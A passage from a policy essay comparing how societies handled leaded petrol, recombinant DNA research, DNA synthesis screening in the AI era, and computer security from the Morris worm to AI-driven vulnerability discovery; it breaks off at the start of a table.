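Kehoe became director of the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati and medical director of Ethyl. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built the laboratory, paid nearly all of his salary and financed most of his research. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population. Hardly anyone else had the funds to check its measurements, though industry funding does not in itself make a measurement wrong.

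Kehoe's central claim was that lead is a natural part of the human body. He had found it in Dayton factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated plant, he tested people in a village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But the villagers used pottery that contained lead for cooking and eating. He had compared exposed people with other exposed people, which makes the effect of exposure look smaller than it is.

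The same problem had come up at the 1925 conference, where Kehoe acknowledged that his unexposed laboratory animals had absorbed lead. Ethyl had been storing returned cans of its additive near the animals, and lead dust had got into their room. Aub insisted that normal people had no lead in their urine or stools. He was probably wrong, since the 1926 investigators found small amounts in ten laboratory workers with no known exposure. Kehoe was right that ordinary Americans carried lead, but it did not follow that the lead was natural or harmless.

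Kehoe also believed in a threshold, and told the senators that young children did not develop lead poisoning below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He defined poisoning as an illness that a doctor could recognise, which excluded any subtler damage.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while measuring lead isotopes to find the age of the Earth. His samples contained far more lead than theory predicted, because lead from his chemicals and the air had contaminated them. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and chemicals, where he could measure traces of lead that contamination had hidden from other researchers.

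In September 1965 Patterson published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. From the amounts of lead in rocks, water and air, he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their bodies would naturally contain. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, against more than 1 microgram in cities, a 2,000-fold increase. Patterson thought the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were typical but not natural.

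These were estimates, and they did not show that anyone was ill. Stronger evidence came later from old ice and bones. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had increased more than 200-fold since 800 BC, with the sharpest rise after 1940.

Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. Patterson later wrote to Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had offered research money in return for favourable results, and that some of his university's trustees had tried to have him fired. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts. The timing alone does not prove retaliation, and Needleman himself opposed the lead industry.

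In 1966 Patterson and Kehoe testified a week apart before the Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased despite growing traffic. Needleman points out that more of the early samples than the later ones came from industrial sites, which could have hidden an increase. Patterson cited federal monitoring data that showed lead rising there. But the National Academy of Sciences left him off the panel for its first report on airborne lead, published in 1972. Employees of DuPont and Ethyl served as consultants and drafted sections of the report.

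### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Patterson had shown how much lead people carried, but not whether ordinary amounts damaged children. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, investigated this by collecting baby teeth, which store lead for years, whereas blood mostly reflects recent exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported on teeth from 2,335 young schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning.

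Researchers gave psychological tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. After adjustment for factors such as parents' intelligence and mothers' education, the average IQ was 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. Teachers, who did not know the children's lead levels, also rated 2,146 children. The more lead a group of children had in their teeth, the more of them the teachers described as distractible or disorganised.

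A gap of 4.5 IQ points is too small to notice in one child but matters across a population. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if everyone lost 4.5 points, the share of people scoring below 70 would nearly double, from 2.3% to about 4.5%.

The psychologist Claire Ernhart and other critics argued that poverty or poor parenting could explain both the children's lead levels and their low scores. In 1983 an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) panel decided that the study neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead harmed children. After Needleman reanalysed his data, the agency accepted his results. In 1991 Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, who had both been expert witnesses for the industry's side in a lead pollution case, accused him of scientific misconduct. A hearing board at his university found errors in how he had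 described his methods but no misconduct.

By then the conclusion no longer depended on Needleman's study alone. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven long-term studies of 1,333 children. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of 1.9. The loss per microgram was greatest at the lowest levels, where Kehoe had expected no harm. The studies could not randomly assign children to lead exposure, but their agreement makes poverty a less likely explanation. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, states that no level of lead is known to be safe.

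### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency proposed limits on lead in 1972, when few published studies supported them. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the official who drafted the proposal had trouble finding scientists who would defend it in public. The final rule, issued in 1973, required refiners to cut the average lead content in steps to 0.5 grams per gallon.

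Ethyl and other manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency needed proof that lead from petrol had actually harmed people. A panel of three judges ruled against the agency, but in March 1976 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule, five votes to four.

Judge J. Skelly Wright's majority opinion depended on the meaning of "endanger". Something can endanger people before it injures anyone, so the agency could act on a significant risk. The more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify action. The agency could also draw a conclusion from many suggestive studies, even if none was decisive. Petrol did not have to be the sole cause of harm, and the agency could consider how much it added to the lead people absorbed from food and paint.

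The dissenting judges still thought the evidence too weak. The majority required the agency to explain its reasoning from the facts, but rejected Kehoe's rule for fuel additives in favour of a limited form of precaution. If the court had demanded proof of harm to children with no symptoms, the limits would have had to wait at least until Needleman's study of teeth three years later.

### The fall in petrol lead and blood lead

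Refiners had another reason to remove lead besides its toxicity, because lead coats the catalyst in catalytic converters and stops them working. Car makers began fitting converters widely in 1975 models to reduce smog, so a separate EPA rule required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from mid-1974. Leaded petrol would have declined as old cars wore out, even if the manufacturers had won in court.

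The national health survey found that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, as the lead used in petrol fell by roughly half. Among children aged 1 to 5, the average fell from 15 micrograms in 1976–80 to 3.6 in the next survey, in 1988–91, and the share with 10 micrograms or more fell from 88% to 9%. Food companies were also phasing out lead solder in cans, so petrol does not explain the entire decline, but blood lead had closely followed petrol lead even over short periods.

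An Italian experiment gave more direct evidence. In the 1970s, researchers had refiners supply the Turin area with petrol whose lead had a distinctive mix of isotopes. The isotopes then appeared in residents' blood, which let the researchers trace about a quarter of the lead in the blood of people in Turin directly to petrol.

The American survey results helped defeat a proposal in 1982 to relax the limits. In 1985 EPA economists assessed a much stricter one, which would cut lead from 1.1 to 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. They estimated these effects for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars:

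| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Less medical care and special teaching for children | 600 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra refining costs | −608 |
| **Net benefit** | **about 1,315** |

Lower blood pressure among adults would have added $5.9 billion to the estimated benefits, but the agency did not rely on this figure because the research was new. Even without it, the benefits were about three times the costs. The estimate of benefits for children was too low because it mainly covered those with the highest blood lead and left out the earnings that other children might lose.

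A trading scheme made it cheaper to cut lead in petrol. Between late 1982 and 1987, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell its unused rights to one that needed longer to install new equipment. From 1985 refiners could also bank these rights for later use, which the EPA expected would by itself reduce costs by more than $200 million. Trading let older refineries adjust more slowly without increasing the total lead the rules allowed.

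The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Some manufacturers kept resisting elsewhere. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes newspaper advertisements in New Zealand in which the additive maker Octel linked unleaded petrol to cancer and compared lead to salt and sugar. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, almost a century after the first sales in Ohio. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

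In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben used blood surveys, records of petrol use and published estimates of lead's effect on IQ to estimate the lasting damage in the United States. They calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 each on average. People born in the late 1960s had lost nearly six on average. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to infer blood lead levels before 1976 from petrol consumption. They also cover lead from all sources, including paint and pipes, though petrol was a large one.

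### Why experience taught so little

Lead poisoning was harder to investigate than a boiler explosion, which left wreckage for engineers to examine. Doctors could not see the typical injury, which appeared years after exposure and came from many small doses that no victim could trace to a particular company. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes Henderson's warning in April 1925 that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

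Leaded petrol is a difficult case for Wildavsky's rule for choosing between anticipation and resilience. In 1925 nobody could predict the danger well, so the rule would probably have favoured selling it. But resilience requires someone to notice that something has gone wrong, and even after people noticed, stopping further exposure could not undo the harm already done to children.

Ethyl's control of the evidence made the delay worse. The company had promised to stop if anyone proved harm, but it also paid for most of the research that might have proved it. Critics of AI companies now similarly complain that calls for more evidence can delay regulation.

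Defenders of gradual learning can reply that lead was eventually removed from petrol because of evidence. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) finds that challenges to the industry had little influence for about fifty years, after which independent research supported the phase-out. The dates support this reply, since only eleven years passed between Patterson's paper and the court's decision, and the blood surveys then influenced policy within a few years. The main failure was the lack of independent measurement between 1926 and 1965. Governments could have funded such measurement at little cost compared with the harm.

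The reply is persuasive about which institution was missing, but it overstates the role of evidence. Catalytic converters had already created a market for unleaded petrol, and the court let the EPA act before the best studies of children existed. Without the converters and the ruling, children would have gone on absorbing more lead while researchers collected proof.

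## Recombinant DNA: starting strict and relaxing as evidence arrived

Refiners sold leaded petrol for decades while researchers slowly collected proof of harm. Biologists were more cautious with gene splicing, and in 1974 they postponed some of their own experiments even though they had no evidence that the technique had hurt anyone. They resumed under strict rules, which the US government then loosened over about six years.

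### What biologists feared

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different organisms. An enzyme cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, often leaving a few unpaired bases at each end. Two pieces cut by the same enzyme have matching ends, so a piece of frog DNA will stick to a piece of bacterial DNA, and a second enzyme seals the join. The researcher usually splices the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and puts it into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies the plasmid and the foreign DNA in it as it multiplies. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had done this by 1973.

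*E. coli* was convenient because researchers knew it well, but it also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A researcher might swallow a few bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, and nobody could predict the effects.

In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, eleven American scientists, including Berg, Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that science might lose some worthwhile experiments. The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found adequate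 ways to stop the molecules spreading. It had no legal force, but no researcher is known to have defied it.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 150 people came, nearly all of them scientists. They knew little more about the hazards than they had the previous summer. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* lists what they did not know, including how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them. It adds that molecular biologists did not generally do the experiments needed to answer such questions, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

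Participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should resume, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. They wanted protection to be "greater at the beginning" and to change as methods improved and risks were reassessed. They defined four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. They emphasized biological barriers even more, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone some experiments, including those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and those with toxin genes.

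The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this outline into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment rose in strictness from P1 to P4, and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million survive outside laboratory conditions. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama bred a strain that met this standard because it needed nutrients missing from the gut and died in bile. Stricter containment of one kind could make up for looser containment of the other. To clone DNA from primates, for example, researchers needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, whose weakness had been confirmed in animals and people.

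### When a pause is worth its cost

In the same year as the letter, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a paper on whether to develop a piece of wild land. They showed that if the development is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

Suppose a new technique has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being hazardous. Using it brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 40 if it is hazardous. A pause lets researchers find out which it is, and they drop the technique if it is hazardous.

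| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 |
| Pause at a cost of 1, and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8 |
| Pause at a cost of 5, and learn the truth | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Pause at a cost of 1, and learn nothing | 5 − 1 = 4 |

Learning the truth is worth at most 4, the expected loss it prevents (10% of 40). Even a test that catches only half of all hazards, with no false alarms, makes the pause worth 9 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is still better than going ahead. But the case for pausing depends on the harm being hard to stop. If researchers could notice trouble early and limit the loss to 5, going ahead would be worth 8.5 and the pause only 8.

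The pause of 1974–75 produced almost no new information about the hazards, but it gave biologists time to design containment, which can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything more. If containment reduces the value of the research by 1 and the possible loss from 40 to 10, going ahead with it is worth 9 − 1 − 1 = 7. Researchers can then collect evidence while they work, and drop the containment if the evidence is reassuring.

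### How NIH relaxed the rules

Much of the evidence came from people who had not been prominent at Asilomar. In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen. The strain had lived in laboratories for over fifty years and lost much of its ability to colonise people. When British volunteers swallowed it, it generally disappeared within days. The specialists concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. In January 1978 virologists at Ascot, England, judged that viral DNA inside K-12 was usually less dangerous than the virus itself, which many laboratories already handled under milder rules.

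NIH scientists also tested the fear directly with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. They spliced its DNA into *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former army centre for biological weapons research, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. In two papers in *Science* in 1979, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and their colleagues reported that the bacteria did not infect the mice. Some purified DNA did infect mice when injected, notably constructs that carried two joined copies of the viral genome, but it was far less infectious than the virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that these infections deserved more attention and that one mouse virus could not represent every possible hazard.

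| Date | Main changes to the guidelines |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | Four physical and three biological levels; outright ban on the riskiest experiments |
| December 1978 | Several classes of experiment exempt; lower containment for most others, including viral DNA; more public members on oversight committees |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 allowed at the lowest levels |
| 1981 | Most work with K-12 exempt |
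| April 1982 | No outright bans; the riskiest experiments need approval in advance |

NIH made its first large revision before the polyoma results appeared in print, relying mostly on the judgement of the specialists at Falmouth and Ascot, along with existing research on K-12. The mouse experiments had more influence on the later changes. Wallace Rowe, who helped to run them, had an awkward double role, because he also sat on the NIH advisory committee and co-sponsored the proposal to free K-12 from most restrictions.

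Relaxing the rules seems to have been right. In more than four decades of work under the looser rules, no known outbreak of infection has come from bacteria carrying spliced genes. This is much stronger evidence of safety than the absence of outbreaks before 1979, which might only have meant that the containment worked.

The strict rules hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, and came home with rat DNA because of contamination. A rival group working with the young company Genentech built its insulin gene chemically, which avoided the restrictions on human DNA, and its insulin reached patients in 1982. The rules therefore mainly burdened researchers and, to the extent that they delayed drugs, patients. This harm was smaller than the harm from lead and, unlike it,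 largely ended when the rules changed.

Starting strict also gave biologists a reason to seek evidence, because those who wanted to work in ordinary laboratories needed somebody to show that this was safe. Kehoe's rule had given Ethyl no reason to search for harm. An incentive to find safety can also bias research, but NIH paid for the key experiments and published them for critics to dispute. The agency could also revise its guidelines without an act of Congress. Members introduced several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and if one had passed, each later change might have taken years.

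### Local oversight in Cambridge

In the summer of 1976 Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory met opposition from some of its own scientists and from Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council imposed a moratorium on P3 and P4 work and appointed a review board of residents. The board included a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, but no recombinant DNA researchers. Its members spent more than 100 hours on the question and made scientists from both sides argue in front of them.

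In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research, with more safeguards than NIH required. The council then passed an ordinance that set up a city biohazards committee, added monitoring and health checks for laboratory workers, and banned P4 work in Cambridge. Lay people had reached roughly the same conclusion as the experts, which is evidence against the claim that public involvement would have stopped the science. The industry still came to the city. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory there in the early 1980s, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres for such firms. Clear local rules may have helped, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surely mattered more.

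### What Asilomar left out

Unlike the residents of Cambridge, the public had no say at Asilomar. Most of the people who judged the risk there wanted to do the experiments, and the only outsiders were a few lawyers and journalists. Historians such as Susan Wright have argued that this narrowed the question to how to keep bacteria in a laboratory, a technical problem that biologists could solve. Enforcement was also weak. The guidelines bound institutions with NIH funding, while companies complied voluntarily. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and the public found out only months later, from a journalist.

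The organisers also set aside deliberate misuse, although containment works only if the people in the laboratory want to keep the organism there. This was a serious omission even then, because the Soviet Union was starting a large secret programme that would use genetic engineering to develop weapons.

A voluntary pause could work in 1974 because few people had the skills to break it. The materials were scarce, the leading researchers knew one another, and most depended on a handful of public funders. None of this is true today. Students now splice genes in school, and companies deliver DNA to order.

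In February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting, some 300 people gathered at Asilomar to reconsider its legacy. They came from a wider range of fields than in 1975, including the social sciences and security, and this time the agenda included biological weapons and AI. They also discussed "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists who had hoped to work towards such organisms had publicly called for nobody to make them. Like the 1974 letter, their call has the advantage of coming early, because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. A voluntary pause would do little about the many techniques that are already widespread.

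### Checking orders for DNA

In 2002 American researchers announced that they had assembled infectious poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Anyone with the necessary skill could now make the virus from a published sequence, without a sample. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, mention two later warnings: researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks.

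Suppliers responded by screening orders. Software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff verify the customer's identity and investigate any match. The larger companies began doing this voluntarily in the late 2000s through an industry consortium, and the US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

AI has made screening more urgent because it may weaken the other main barrier, the need for skill. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).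 Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter's warning to the White House that the knowledge barriers to such weapons may "meaningfully erode". AI companies have an obvious interest in safeguards that another industry has to run, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter. Mehta and Hopkins caution, however, that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small competitors.

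Screening is a downstream defence against misuse of AI, since it leaves the models unchanged and is meant to stop an attacker from turning a design into physical material. For DNA synthesis itself, screening is a form of nonproliferation.

### The rules in December 2026

| | Status | Who it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility |
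| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | All suppliers and users | None, as the guidance is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposal of December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains the American policy, which replaces a 2024 framework and arrived 15 months late. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that campaigns for compulsory screening and has an OpenAI grant to improve the sharing of information on AI biothreats, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research*.) Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA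 and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software by trying to defeat it. The policy also requires new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to run only jobs authorised by approved software, apart from limited offline use.

According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, British suppliers should check the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would go furthest, because it covers suppliers whoever their customers are. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites a RAND Europe estimate that compulsory screening across the EU would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, against €193 million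 for voluntary measures. Compulsory screening would avoid about €6 of losses for every euro spent. These figures depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a catastrophic attack, on which nobody has good data, so they are more useful for comparing the two policies than for judging either one alone.

### Known gaps

The biggest gap in US screening requirements is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may well screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would require all suppliers to screen.

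Experts quoted in Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, also point out that the new policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, that organisms can be altered without ordering DNA, and that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. Screening can also miss an order that looks harmless on its own, so GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for suppliers to keep records that would let investigators trace a threat to its source.

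AI makes screening harder to keep up to date, because software that looks for known sequences may not recognise a new design with the same function. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues reported that proteins redesigned with AI could get past some screening tools. They had already told the tools' developers, and updated versions caught most of the designs before the paper came out.

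*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy is sensible, but it weakens evidence-based governance because, while anyone can recalculate Waymo's crash rate, the public will have to take the results of screening tests largely on trust.

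### If an attack gets through

Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, supports screening but calls it one tool among many. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), likewise places prevention alongside detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. One reason is that an attacker who expects quick detection, little damage and a good chance of being identified has less reason to try. These preparations would not deter someone indifferent to failure, but they would still reduce deaths.

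Laboratories can sequence genetic material from sewage to spot an unfamiliar pathogen before hospitals fill up. Stockpiles of good masks protect essential workers while scientists identify the pathogen, and ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can make indoor air safer against almost any airborne pathogen. These measures require little prediction, which is what Wildavsky valued in resilience. But they are easy to neglect between pandemics because nobody can identify the people they saved.

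Gene technology speeds up vaccine development, but a vaccine can still arrive too late to prevent a pandemic. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines from it within days, without waiting for a sample of the virus. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days after the sequence was published. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of 100 days. But the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic after 60 days, so even a vaccine that met the goal would have come too late to prevent the pandemic.

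## Computer security: from early worms to the flood of flaws found by AI

A software company can fix a mistake in its code within days and send the fix to millions of computers within hours, whereas even the fastest vaccine takes months to design and produce. Computer security is therefore a favourable case for letting a technology spread and fixing what goes wrong. For nearly forty years these fixes have kept the internet usable, although some of the worst attacks used flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. In 2026 AI models began finding flaws much faster than people could fix them.

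A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another person's files. An exploit is a program or method that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Patches protect only those who install them, and people may hesitate to install one because changing one part of a working system can break another.

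### The Morris worm and the first response centre

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet, which then mostly connected universities, laboratories and military sites. The worm infected the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use, but it destroyed no files. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess from the time, which assumed that the internet had about 60,000 machines and that the worm had reached a tenth of them.

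Within about a day, programmers at several universities had worked out how to stop the worm, but they had trouble telling other sites. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could not receive the emails explaining the remedy. A friend of Morris posted instructions anonymously on the first night, but hardly anyone saw them in time.

Later that month the US Defense Department's research agency had Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center, the first computer emergency response team. Its staff took calls at any hour, found the right experts for each problem and circulated advice they had checked. The centre had no power over anyone's computer. It solved a communication problem cheaply, and other countries and companies soon copied it.

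### Slammer and the patch that people had not installed

A response centre can help only if an attack spreads more slowly than people can react. The worms of the early 2000s often spread too fast for that. Microsoft had published a patch before each of the worms described below appeared.

| Worm | Patch published | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 13 July 2001 | 25 |
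| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 |

Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers that ran a Microsoft database program. David Moore, Vern Paxson and their colleagues reconstructed its spread from network records. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. At the initial pace, it would have grown from one computer to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged the network and slowed it down. Code Red had doubled about every 37 minutes, so 16 doublings would have taken it about ten hours.

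Slammer disrupted services through the traffic it created, though it did not delete or steal anything. Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines stopped working for a time, Continental Airlines cancelled flights, and emergency dispatchers near Seattle had to use pen and paper. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, operators lost a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down.

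Some administrators had not installed the patch, which was six months old, because installation was awkward or because they wanted to test it first. Many people did not know they had the vulnerable program, because other companies had built it into their own products. Even Microsoft had left some of its machines unpatched. Everyone who needed to know the cause and the remedy could have looked them up, unlike the engineers who had tried to work out why boilers exploded.

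### Automatic updates and bug bounties

In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that security should take priority over new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took training and reviewed old code. In October 2003, it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. In August 2004, Microsoft released a large free update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, and the company urged users to accept automatic updates.

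Automatic updating was probably the most useful of these changes, because installing a fix no longer depended on millions of people noticing a warning and acting on it. Large worms became rarer after 2004, though Microsoft's changes were not the only reason. Home routers and internet providers had also begun to block unwanted traffic, and criminals were learning that they could earn more from an infection that nobody noticed.

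Companies also had to decide how to treat outsiders who found flaws. Some threatened them with legal action. Netscape, which made an early web browser, tried paying them instead in 1995. These payments, called bug bounties, spread slowly. Google introduced them for its websites in 2010, and Microsoft began offering them in 2013. In a 2016 trial at the US Defense Department, outsiders found 138 genuine flaws at a total cost of about $150,000. Many finders also give the software's maker a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and if it doesn't, publication gives users a chance to protect themselves.

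Customers bore most of the costs of learning. Software licences usually exclude liability for damage, so banks and airlines covered their own losses from Slammer. A boiler insurer had a financial reason to inspect carefully, because it paid when its inspectors missed a crack. Microsoft had no comparable liability, so the pressure to improve its security had to come from the fear of losing large customers.

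### Why Kapoor and Narayanan see a precedent for AI

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use this history as evidence for resilience. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, yet governments did not respond by restricting access to computers or the internet. Instead, companies built better browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, paid for reports of flaws and improved how they delivered patches. These measures worked wherever an attack came from.

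Kapoor and Narayanan's more interesting evidence concerns tools that find flaws automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would reach each part of a program. They argue that such tools have been "superhuman" for years, because no person could test software on that scale. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by 2025.

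Defenders had some built-in advantages. They could test a program before releasing it, they knew the system better than outsiders did, and one fix could protect every user. If the same holds for language models, giving everyone access to them may help defenders more than attackers.

The two authors acknowledge that during the earlier transition, worms briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. They also expect real danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are poorly defended now.

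The history of fuzzers may be a poor guide to how language models will affect the offence-defence balance. A fuzzer mostly reports crashes, and someone with skill still has to judge whether a crash is a security problem and what to do about it. This kept fuzzers from being of much use to unskilled attackers, but language models can do more of the skilled work.

The other weakness is that the reforms reached some users much later than others. In May 2017, thirteen years after Microsoft began pressing home users to accept automatic updates, the WannaCry worm disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The infected organisations were running versions of Windows that were out of date or lacked the patch. A hospital can't always update quickly, because a scanner may depend on an old version of Windows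 that only the scanner's manufacturer can change.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

Since 1999, security specialists have numbered publicly known flaws in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The list is now growing faster than ever before. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new records for 2026 by 13 November. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the flaws now appearing to AI-assisted searching.

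| | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
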